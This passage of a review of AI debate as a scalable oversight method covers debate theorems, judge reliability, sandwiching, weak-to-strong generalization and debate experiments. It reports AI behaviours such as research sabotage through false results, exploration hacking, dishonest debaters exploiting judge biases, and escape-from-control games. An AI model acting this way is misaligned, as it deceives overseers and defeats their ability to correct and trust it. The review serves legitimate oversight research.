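In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debate protocols that limit the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. One of their examples is a long legal contract. Suppose it has 500 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. Alice, one of the debaters, writes down her prediction of the lawyer's verdict on each clause. Bob, the other debater, can also predict the verdicts. He picks one of Alice's predictions that he thinks is wrong, and the lawyer reads only that clause.

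The theorem covers questions that a procedure guided by human judgment could settle in a polynomial number of steps. For these questions, an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if the dishonest debater has exponentially more computing power. The result also covers AI systems whose steps involve chance, which the 2018 protocol handled badly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a version of one theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

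The protocol assumes that the debaters can carry out the whole procedure. This is reasonable for 500 clauses, because Bob can check them all. It is much less reasonable for a question that splits into 99 subclaims, each of which splits into 99 more, because three levels of splitting produce 970,299 final subclaims. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's work to a single question even here, but that the debaters still have to work through the whole tree. The protocol therefore handles obfuscated arguments by excluding questions whose arguments are too large for the debaters to check.

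### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) tried to handle larger trees. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. If his estimates don't support her claim, Alice has to dispute them, and the debate continues on one of the subclaims.

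Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps that must all be right, and neither debater knows which step, if any, is wrong. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being right, so if the steps are independent, he should give the whole argument only a 37% chance. Alice would have to show that Bob is too doubtful about particular steps, but she doesn't know which steps deserve more confidence.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change the conclusion. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because raising the probability of each step from 99% to 100% raises the probability that the whole argument is correct from 37% to 100%.

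An honest argument with 100 essential steps is unstable for the same reason. The protocol gives no answer to unstable questions. Buhl and colleagues consider this safe, but not very useful if many important questions are unstable. The honest arguments about the physics puzzles were also long chains in which one error could be fatal. The theorem is an advance on the problem of obfuscated arguments, but it does not cover many of the arguments in which obfuscation is hardest to detect.

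Li and colleagues identify two other limitations. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so debaters could still be dishonest about a small fraction of them. Also, Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on what Alice does, which would make it harder to learn.

### Measuring how sensitive an argument is

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that removes both limitations for the same class of questions. In their example, an AI called Alice has written a social science paper and must defend one of the paper's assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the relevant published papers are sound and support it.

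Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers qualify, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which claims are false, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of choosing a false one. After ten independent attempts, the chance of catching Alice is about 95%.

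If Alice says only 50 papers qualify, a single false claim can change the result, and Bob has only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she then loses.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 for the claim about 66 papers and 50 for the claim about 50 papers. If an argument has *d* levels, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, one debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching the error, whereas the full tree has nearly a million final subclaims. On every question, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

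They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can use people's answers to questions but not any knowledge of how they reach them. Theorists who want to cover more sensitive arguments will have to drop that assumption.

The protocol still requires Alice to find a suitable way to split the question, and everyone has to agree on how the sub-answers combine. If 40 of the 66 papers used the same faulty dataset, they shouldn't count as 40 separate votes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026, warns that debate may not work for many alignment research tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

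For some questions, a second debater may be unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubted that developers could count on having two equally able AIs, at least one of them truthful. They designed protocols in which one AI has to convince a judge who checks a sample of its claims. These protocols work if the result would stay the same even when a small fraction of the human judgments were wrong. How many judgments must be checked depends mainly on the size of that fraction, so a long document may not need many more checks than a short one.

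An earlier proof by other researchers had shown that no such method can work for every question, because some answers depend on every judgment being right. According to Li and colleagues, Chen's method also needs a full description of the calculation at the start, whereas debaters can split up a question as they go. An opponent may therefore be most useful when nobody can set out the whole argument in advance.

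### How much the judge reads, and what happens when the judge is wrong

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how little of a debate a judge needs to read. One debater, Alice, writes out the result of every step in a long calculation, and the other, Bob, names one step that doesn't follow from those before it. If the calculation is a circuit with 1,048,576 logic gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate. The judge reads those 20 bits plus the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

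"Debate is efficient with your time" proves that for every question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This is encouraging because human time is scarce. But the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws real debaters may be unable to find. It also doesn't measure how much effort the judge needs to understand each bit. Anybody can check a logic gate, but a judge may have to read much of an argument about transit policy to understand a single step.

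When a judge reads so little, a single wrong judgment can decide the debate. A judge may be right about 99% of all the claims that could come up, but that accuracy provides no protection if a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards the other 1%.

Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In a paper published in June 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata proposed diverse juries as a possible remedy and said it was crucial to test judges on the worst claims a debater could lead them to.

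A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. If five independent judges each have a 70% chance of being right about a claim, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If a shared bias reduces each judge's chance to 30%, the majority will be right only 16% of the time, which is worse than using one judge.

Experiments in 2026 suggest that AI judges often share their mistakes:

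- *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that increasing a jury from one copy of a small model to five raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent either.
- In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three judges from two model families all accepted the same wrong computer programs 16.4% of the time, 2.38 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.
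- Carro and colleagues gave AI judges either a true or a false general belief about a topic and let them discuss each debate. In panels of seven similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those in a wrong minority corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

The last result supports diversity, but the diverse judges differed in both their underlying models and their assigned personalities, so it isn't clear which difference helped. Human judges may also do better if they look for contradictions, though the evidence comes from too few cases to establish this. In the experiment on rhetorical tricks by Liu and colleagues, judges who decided based on inconsistencies sided with the debater using a trick in two of eight cases, compared with 63% of cases for other judges.

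### What the proofs leave to experiment

Buhl and colleagues' 2025 sketch places the proofs within a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The system is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The AI works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a report, after which the developers reset the datacentre. Debate training continues throughout, and the developers tolerate some errors because a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster in this setting.

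A proof could show that honest debaters can win with realistic amounts of computation. The rest of the argument needs other evidence:

| Assumption | Evidence that Buhl and colleagues suggest | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training brings the debaters close to their best strategies | Further training brings little improvement | Evidence that ordinary training methods can get there in a realistic time |
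| Debaters try every strategy that would earn a high reward | Keep one debater fixed, train the other against it, and see how much the fixed one's reward falls | A reliable way to guarantee this |
| People's systematic errors are limited | Trial debates, including some on mathematics with known answers | A way to decide how few errors are few enough |
| A model that stands in for human judges imitates them faithfully | Tests showing that it isn't capable of deliberate deception | Assurance that a very capable judge model would pass |
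| Small errors don't change the conclusions | None | All of it |

Random errors by the judge should cancel out during training, so the third assumption concerns only systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgment to be among the hardest parts of the case. They also noted that some truths are hard to defend step by step. For example, an experienced researcher may know a project is unpromising without being able to prove it to anyone else.

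The assumption that debaters try every rewarding strategy rules out exploration hacking, in which a debater deliberately leaves good strategies untried. Training could then settle on a poor strategy that looks like the best available. Buhl and colleagues called the lack of guarantees against exploration hacking "a major gap". Their suggestions for closing it include training a separate model to predict how much more reward untried strategies would bring, and checking how much better a trusted model does when it can pick the best of many attempts. They strongly expected that developers would also need new techniques for examining a model's internal workings.

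A debater learns only what the judge rewards, however thoroughly it explores. Buhl and colleagues note that if the judge's verdicts are unreliable, more exploration won't necessarily lead to better outcomes. A guarantee of thorough exploration is therefore worth much more if people's systematic errors are also limited.

### What a proof adds to an untested proposal

Negative results may be the most useful results theorists can produce before experiments are possible. Years before anyone trained a language model to debate, Barnes and Christiano showed that the 2018 guarantee wouldn't carry over to realistic debaters. Li and colleagues' lower bound shows which assumption researchers have to change to make further progress. Both conclusions apply to future models as well as current ones.

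A positive theorem shows that a method can work under certain conditions. That is a reason to pursue the method, but accepting it requires evidence that the conditions hold in practice. Some theorems make this evidence easier to collect. For example, researchers could estimate the sensitivity of real arguments on important questions. Li and colleagues' protocol may be practical if the sensitivity is usually around 4, but it would need far too many debates if the sensitivity is usually around 50. This is the closest thing debate has to the thresholds that guided work on quantum error correction. There is still no comparable figure for how many systematic errors a judge can make.

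A theorem adds much less when it assumes what critics dispute. One way to check is to state each assumption in ordinary words and ask whether a critic would accept it. In Li and colleagues' model, the human verdict on a final subclaim is correct by definition, so the theorem shows that debate can reach the same answer people would reach if they examined the whole tree of subclaims. A critic who worries that people are biased would say that this answer may also be wrong, and the theorem doesn't address that objection. Buhl and colleagues treat the truth of the human answer as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

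Tracking which assumptions remain as a theory develops also helps in judging it. Between 2018 and 2026, theorists stopped assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power, covered more kinds of question, and replaced guarantees that held on average with guarantees for each question. They still assumed that the judge's final verdicts were reliable, although in 2018 Irving and colleagues had listed poor judges as their first worry.

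Finally, a reader should check whether the theorem covers the questions the proposal is meant to answer. Stability is a natural requirement when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence, but a single missed weakness can make the claim that a computer network is secure false, so the claim's sensitivity grows with the number of parts in the network. Doubly-efficient debate could still help if the debaters can check every part themselves. If the network is too large for that, none of these theorems guarantees that an honest debater would find the weakness.

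## Telling when models are capable enough for a real test

Proofs don't establish whether judges are reliable. Experiments can test this, but a proposal gets a real test only with suitable models. In debate, the debaters must argue well enough to help the judge, or the method will look worthless even if the idea is sound. The questions must also be too hard for the judge to answer alone, or even excellent debaters will have nothing to add.

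### The testing window

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) describe both ends of the window with a simple curve. As a model's general ability rises, its skill at a particular game stays flat until the model can play at all, then climbs, then levels off. They call the two flat stretches task incompetence and task saturation.

They checked the curve on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. Models below a certain level of general ability wrote programs that all played about equally badly. The best models found the perfect strategy, which is to land on 1, 6, 11 and 16 on the way to 21, so a more intelligent model can't improve on their play.

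A real test of debate needs debaters skilled enough to find and explain flaws, and a judge weak enough to need their help but able enough to follow it. GPT-4 debated poorly in 2023 because it wasn't yet skilled enough. As models improve, it has become more common for them to be too capable for the test questions. When Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal looked for debate questions in 2026, they had to drop four sets of logic and programming problems because their models already answered nearly all of them correctly.

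### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to create such a window deliberately. She used health advice as an example. OpenAI's GPT-3 had absorbed more about illness than the people who answer health questions on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could.

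Cotra's design, called sandwiching, uses a model whose knowledge of a task falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts must get expert-quality answers from the model without help from the experts, who only score the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that the experts can catch their mistakes.

Cotra thought that if a method worked in several fields, and for people at several levels of ability, it would probably keep working as models went from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. This is reasonable for a small step, but much less reassuring about a model far ahead of every expert.

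One commenter pointed out that people have faced a similar problem for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner with legal training would. If the comparison is fair, sandwiching experiments should often fail, which would be useful to know. In 2021 Cotra wasn't sure that models were strong enough to take part in debates or give evaluators much help.

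### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. One set of questions, MMLU, came largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, was about long stories like those Parrish and colleagues used. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

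| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, using the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit | 90.0% (estimate) | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than either people or the model alone. On both tasks, individuals using the model closed about two-fifths of the gap between the model's best score and the expert score. Participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its long chains of reasoning. On exam questions, some participants asked about each option in a separate conversation to check whether the model's answers contradicted each other.

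The study was small, with five people on each task answering 100 questions with the model and 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group. Without help, one had scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the story questions, well above the model, so they weren't the non-experts that the design requires. But excluding them also made it harder to observe cases where the model didn't help.

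Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no supervisor of a superhuman model could do. They were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Finally, the assistant was trying to help, and Bowman and colleagues thought debate would be a harder and more realistic test because one side has to make the best case for a wrong answer.

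### Weaker models in place of people

Researchers soon began replacing the non-experts with weaker models. In 2023 Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small OpenAI model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They wanted to know whether the strong model would copy the weak one's mistakes or do better than its teacher. They measured the result as

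performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model labelled its training data. An extra training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse when the models had to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task much closer to RLHF. No method worked consistently across settings.

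This work gave the weak supervisor no help, so it tested a different idea from debate. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) later tried combining the two in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which weak labels draw out something the strong model learned earlier. On that account, the method depends on the strong model already having the relevant knowledge.

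The experimental design was probably the most lasting contribution to the study of oversight. Researchers can run it quickly with any pair of models and choose a new pair when the old one becomes too strong for the task. But a weak model's mistakes may be unlike a person's. Burns and colleagues also warned that their strong models had been trained on a great deal of human-level work, which might make their knowledge easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be.

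### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested debate across a capability gap, using pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, could agree or disagree. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the debaters had no hidden text to reveal. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

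They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2. Their measure, macro-F1, prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting nearly everything. It starts with an F1 score for each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 61 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 61%, but its macro-F1 is 38%, because its F1 is about 76% for "correct" and zero for "incorrect".

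| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points, not significant |
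| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points, not significant |

Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable figure for the first pairing, so the gains on three pairings ranged from about 7 to 16 points. In those pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. In training, accepting wrong answers is the error that leads to reward hacking. The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

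The experiment could reliably detect only gains of at least about 3 to 5 points, so the two null results don't rule out a smaller effect.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions that held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two:

- The critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer.
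- The judge checks what the critic claims, instead of merely summarising it.

The first condition requires more than a critic that is better at checking solutions than at producing them. The stronger model had that advantage in every pairing, including the two unsuccessful ones, where the weaker judge could already classify answers about as well as the critic.

For the second condition, they reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. Judges in the successful pairings worked through the solution themselves in 78–100% of these cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, when it tended to report the critic's opinion instead.

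A further experiment shows the upper end of the testing window. Elasky and colleagues kept the debates from the first pairing but replaced the judge with a model as large as the debaters. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge did much better without a critic, while judges' scores after a debate hardly changed. Anyone who ran only this second version might have concluded that debate was nearly useless.

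Five pairings are very few, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either is enough by itself. Elasky and colleagues also identified the conditions after seeing these results, so the conditions are a hypothesis to test on other pairings. In every pairing the critic and judge came from the same developer, so they may miss the same errors.

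In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three mathematics pairings to *When does debate help a weak judge*, and debate helped in two of them. One of those two used the gpt-oss models, which debate hadn't helped on code, so a pair of models can suit one kind of task and not another. The update also casts some doubt on the second condition. In the first code pairing, the judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder, which may explain part of the drop. But the researchers suspected that judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic, even though the prompt told them to check for themselves.

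In the discussion of that update, Julian Michael worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it rewards judges for balanced verdicts, even if they are guessing. The three researchers replied that ordinary accuracy had also risen, by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three original successes. Michael's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, so the setup resembles a grader with an assistant more than the contest Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. The results are good evidence that an independent critic can help a weaker judge, but less convincing evidence that competition between debaters does.

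### What happens as the gap grows

Elasky and colleagues tested fixed pairs of models, while Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings to study how oversight changes with the size of the gap between models. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games for every one the opponent wins. Engels and colleagues took their ratings for general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies.

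Models then played four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from deceiving it or escaping control. In the debate game, where the judge was the overseer, more capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This is encouraging but expected, because the honest debater improves along with the dishonest one. In a game about hidden flaws in programs, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

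Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the risk of failure builds up along the chain, as mistakes do in amplification. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates across a gap of 400 points were low:

- Debate: 51.7%
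- Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer: 13.5%
- Finding hidden flaws in programs: 10.0%
- Stopping a fictional AI from escaping: 9.4%

The rates fell further as the gap widened. Debate's higher rate is misleading because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

These estimates are also reported more precisely than the data justify. The models in the study scored from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four sets. The study supports the view that oversight gets harder as the gap grows, but it doesn't establish how often debate would fail at a particular gap.

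### A checklist to run before reading the result

The evidence suggests four checks, which readers should make before looking at whether debate won, because later checks can easily become excuses for a disappointing result.

| Check | What to look for | What a problem would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Debater skill | Debaters can answer the questions, and can spot wrong answers better than the judge can | A failure may reflect weak debaters instead of a weak method |
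| Judge skill | The judge does clearly worse than the debaters when alone, but can follow and check their claims | A very able judge leaves little for debate to add, and a judge that can't check claims will ignore good arguments or accept bad ones |
| Room for improvement | The judge's unaided score is well below the best achievable score, allowing for errors in the answer key | A null result may mean only that scores had nowhere to go |
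| Distance from the frontier | The debaters are close to the strongest models in use | The result may not hold for debaters that argue or deceive better |

The Gemini pairing passes the first three checks easily. The debater solved five times as many puzzles as the judge, which had plenty of room to improve. The gpt-oss pairing fails the first check on code, because its critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Its null result is therefore poor evidence against debate with a better critic, but a useful warning to a developer planning to use those two models.

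The third check requires a trustworthy score, which is hard to get for open-ended work. Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller models on such tasks and scoring the results with a more powerful model that plays no part in the training. This is sandwiching with a model in place of the experts, and it works only to the extent that people can trust the stronger model.

No published test does well on the fourth check. Engels and colleagues' most capable model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, about twenty months behind the frontier of December 2026. Elasky and colleagues came closer with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but Google and Anthropic had both released stronger models by the end of the year. Kenton and colleagues used an older model, in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, for their training experiment.

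A debate format that failed with weak debaters is worth testing again with better ones. One that succeeded may also need retesting, because it may fail once debaters learn to mislead the judge more skilfully. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models, while keeping the gap in ability between debater and judge about the same, would show whether the benefit lasts as both improve. Cotra's argument for extending sandwiching results to superhuman models depends on such evidence.

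## Choosing a comparison that tests the claim

Even with suitable models, the same debates can pass one test and fail another, depending on what researchers compare them with. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups tested debate using models they had prompted to argue but not trained to win. Some asked whether two advisers are better than one, some whether a debate is better than no help, and some whether any form of checking is better than simply believing the model.

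### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Khan and colleagues ran the first broad test in which models did both the arguing and the judging. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science fiction story and argued for three rounds over a question about it, one defending the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong answer. The judge never saw the story. A program marked the debaters' quotations that matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those. Each transcript was limited to 900 words, so a consultant arguing alone could write twice as much as each debater.

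| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant, wrong half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | Not tested |

The unaided human judges answered a separate set of questions, so the 28-point gain for humans is less exact than it looks.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong human verdicts. In 74% of the wrong verdicts under consultancy, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence. Judges who went wrong after a debate did so most often because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

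Quotations may have mattered more than arguments. In one variation, the debaters could only quote the story, and the model judge was much more accurate than when they could also argue, because free text gave the dishonest debater more ways to persuade. This fits the 2022 finding by Parrish and colleagues that arguments added nothing to well-chosen quotations. The opponent could still be useful, since both debaters chose which passages the judge saw.

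### The same game on nine tasks

Later in 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four models of varying ability. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the debaters and judge saw the same question. The ninth used images that the debaters and judge could all see.

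Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. The results were less clear when the alternative was a judge answering alone. On the tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all four did better still when they could read the article themselves. On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
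|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the debates. Gemini Pro 1.5 had no disadvantage for debate to overcome. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 therefore give the fairest test, and only GPT-3.5 improved. That improvement is fairly weak evidence, because it was one of many such comparisons in the study.

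Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. In theory, extra rounds should help the honest side by letting it expose flaws in its opponent's replies, so Kenton and colleagues called this result a mildly negative sign. They also suggested that the scores may have been disappointing because developers mostly train models to answer questions, not to judge debates, and that a little training in judging would improve them.

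### Why an information gap is the easier test

In Khan's main experiment, the best model judge was as capable as the debaters and lacked only the story, so the only gap between them was in information. Without the story, the judge can do little more than guess, so almost any genuine quotation helps. The judge can also rely on the quotation checker, which limits what a liar can invent. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without the checker, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not tell.

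With a capability gap, the judge has already seen all the material and usually has its own answer. Debate has to improve on the judge's own reasoning, which requires the judge to recognise an argument better than any it would have produced. A program can't mark the valid steps in such an argument the way it can mark exact quotations.

Before settling on stories, Khan and colleagues had tried debates without hidden information, and most of them failed:

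- GPT-4 debated exam questions in front of a weaker judge, Claude 2. The judge did no better than when it answered alone.
- GPT-4 debated in front of another copy of itself on ten sets of questions. Debate beat the simpler methods on only one set, which tests common misconceptions.
- GPT-4 debated graduate-level science questions, of which it could answer fewer than 40%. The debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case.

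They suspected that the weaker judge's reasoning was the obstacle and recommended trying again with the next generation of models. Elasky and colleagues did so in 2026 and found gains where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers.

A capability gap can also make debate look better than it is. When models trained to be honest have to defend a wrong answer in mathematics, they often concede or point out the error in their own solution. If the dishonest side always gave up, the judge would score 100%, but the experiment would not show how debate works with a model willing to lie. This is less of a problem for questions about stories, because a long text usually contains a passage that seems to support the wrong answer.

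People supervising advanced AI will face gaps in both information and reasoning ability. A model may have read a million lines of code that its supervisor hasn't, and it may also reason about them better. If a debate format fails even with an information gap, it is unlikely to be much use. Success with that gap shows that a judge can choose between two selections of evidence, which is only part of what Irving and colleagues claimed in 2018.

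### What should debate have to beat?

Researchers have used or proposed four comparisons:

- **The judge answers alone.** This measures whether the debate adds anything to what the judge already knows.
- **Assigned consultancy.** One adviser argues for an answer that the researchers chose, which is wrong half the time. This measures the value of an opponent when the judge has no reason to trust the adviser.
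- **Open consultancy.** One adviser argues for the answer it considers right. This is closest to ordinary use, since, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, people usually have to decide whether to accept a single model's answer.
- **Simple trust.** The judge accepts whatever the model says, so nobody is supervising it.

Most claims that debate works rest on comparisons with assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that this was probably a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong so often. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) went further in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, calling the earlier comparisons incorrect. In their view, beating consultancy shows only that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only one, which is wrong half the time.

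They also objected to measuring success by the judge's accuracy. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose its own answers to some primary school mathematics problems, it chose correctly more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore beat almost any method that relies on a weak judge's own decisions, so this measure would rate having no oversight as best.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much an adviser gains by telling the truth:

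ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

p_true is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after an adviser argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after an adviser argues for it. If the judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of the two probabilities is about 0.29. If the judge believes both equally, the difference is zero, and training would give the adviser no reason to be honest.

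### A worked example

Suppose a judge working alone is right 65% of the time. With a single adviser, the judge is right 90% of the time when the adviser argues for the right answer and 30% of the time when it argues for the wrong one. After a debate, the judge is right 75% of the time. When the adviser can choose which answer to argue for, it picks the right one on 85% of the questions.

Under assigned consultancy, the judge's accuracy is the average of 90% and 30%, which is 60%. Under open consultancy, it is 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 30% = 81%. The table assumes that all questions are equally hard and treats the judge's accuracy as a probability.

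| Method | Judge's accuracy | Share of the adviser's wrong answers that the judge rejects | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 65% | 65% | 0.62 |
| Assigned consultancy | 60% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Open consultancy | 81% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Simple trust | 85% | 0% | 0 |
| Debate | 75% | 75% | 1.10 |

The same debates beat assigned consultancy by 15 points but lose to open consultancy by 6. Debate would beat open consultancy only if the adviser were right less than 75% of the time.

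Someone who wants the best answer today should just believe an adviser known to be right 85% of the time. Debate does much better when measured by how often the judge would notice a wrong answer, which is what someone needs to know if they are training a model or suspect that it might lie.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. When Gemini Pro 1.5 could choose its side, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the text questions without one. Judges tended to believe a lone consultant whether or not it was right. When an opponent could reply, judges noticed far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate.

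The objection to assigned consultancy is therefore right about ranking methods, but too strong if taken to mean that the earlier experiments were worthless. They tested whether an opponent protects a judge from an untrustworthy adviser, which is a reasonable question, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues grant that the result was worth having. In their own small test, with 100 mathematics questions and a single judge model, debate had the highest agent score difference, and consultancy did worse than the judge alone. But their measure also depends on models lying well when told to, which today's models often don't.

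### Judges who already have opinions

People judging stories have no stake in the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Each person gave an initial verdict, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then gave a final verdict. The models could cite reference sources.

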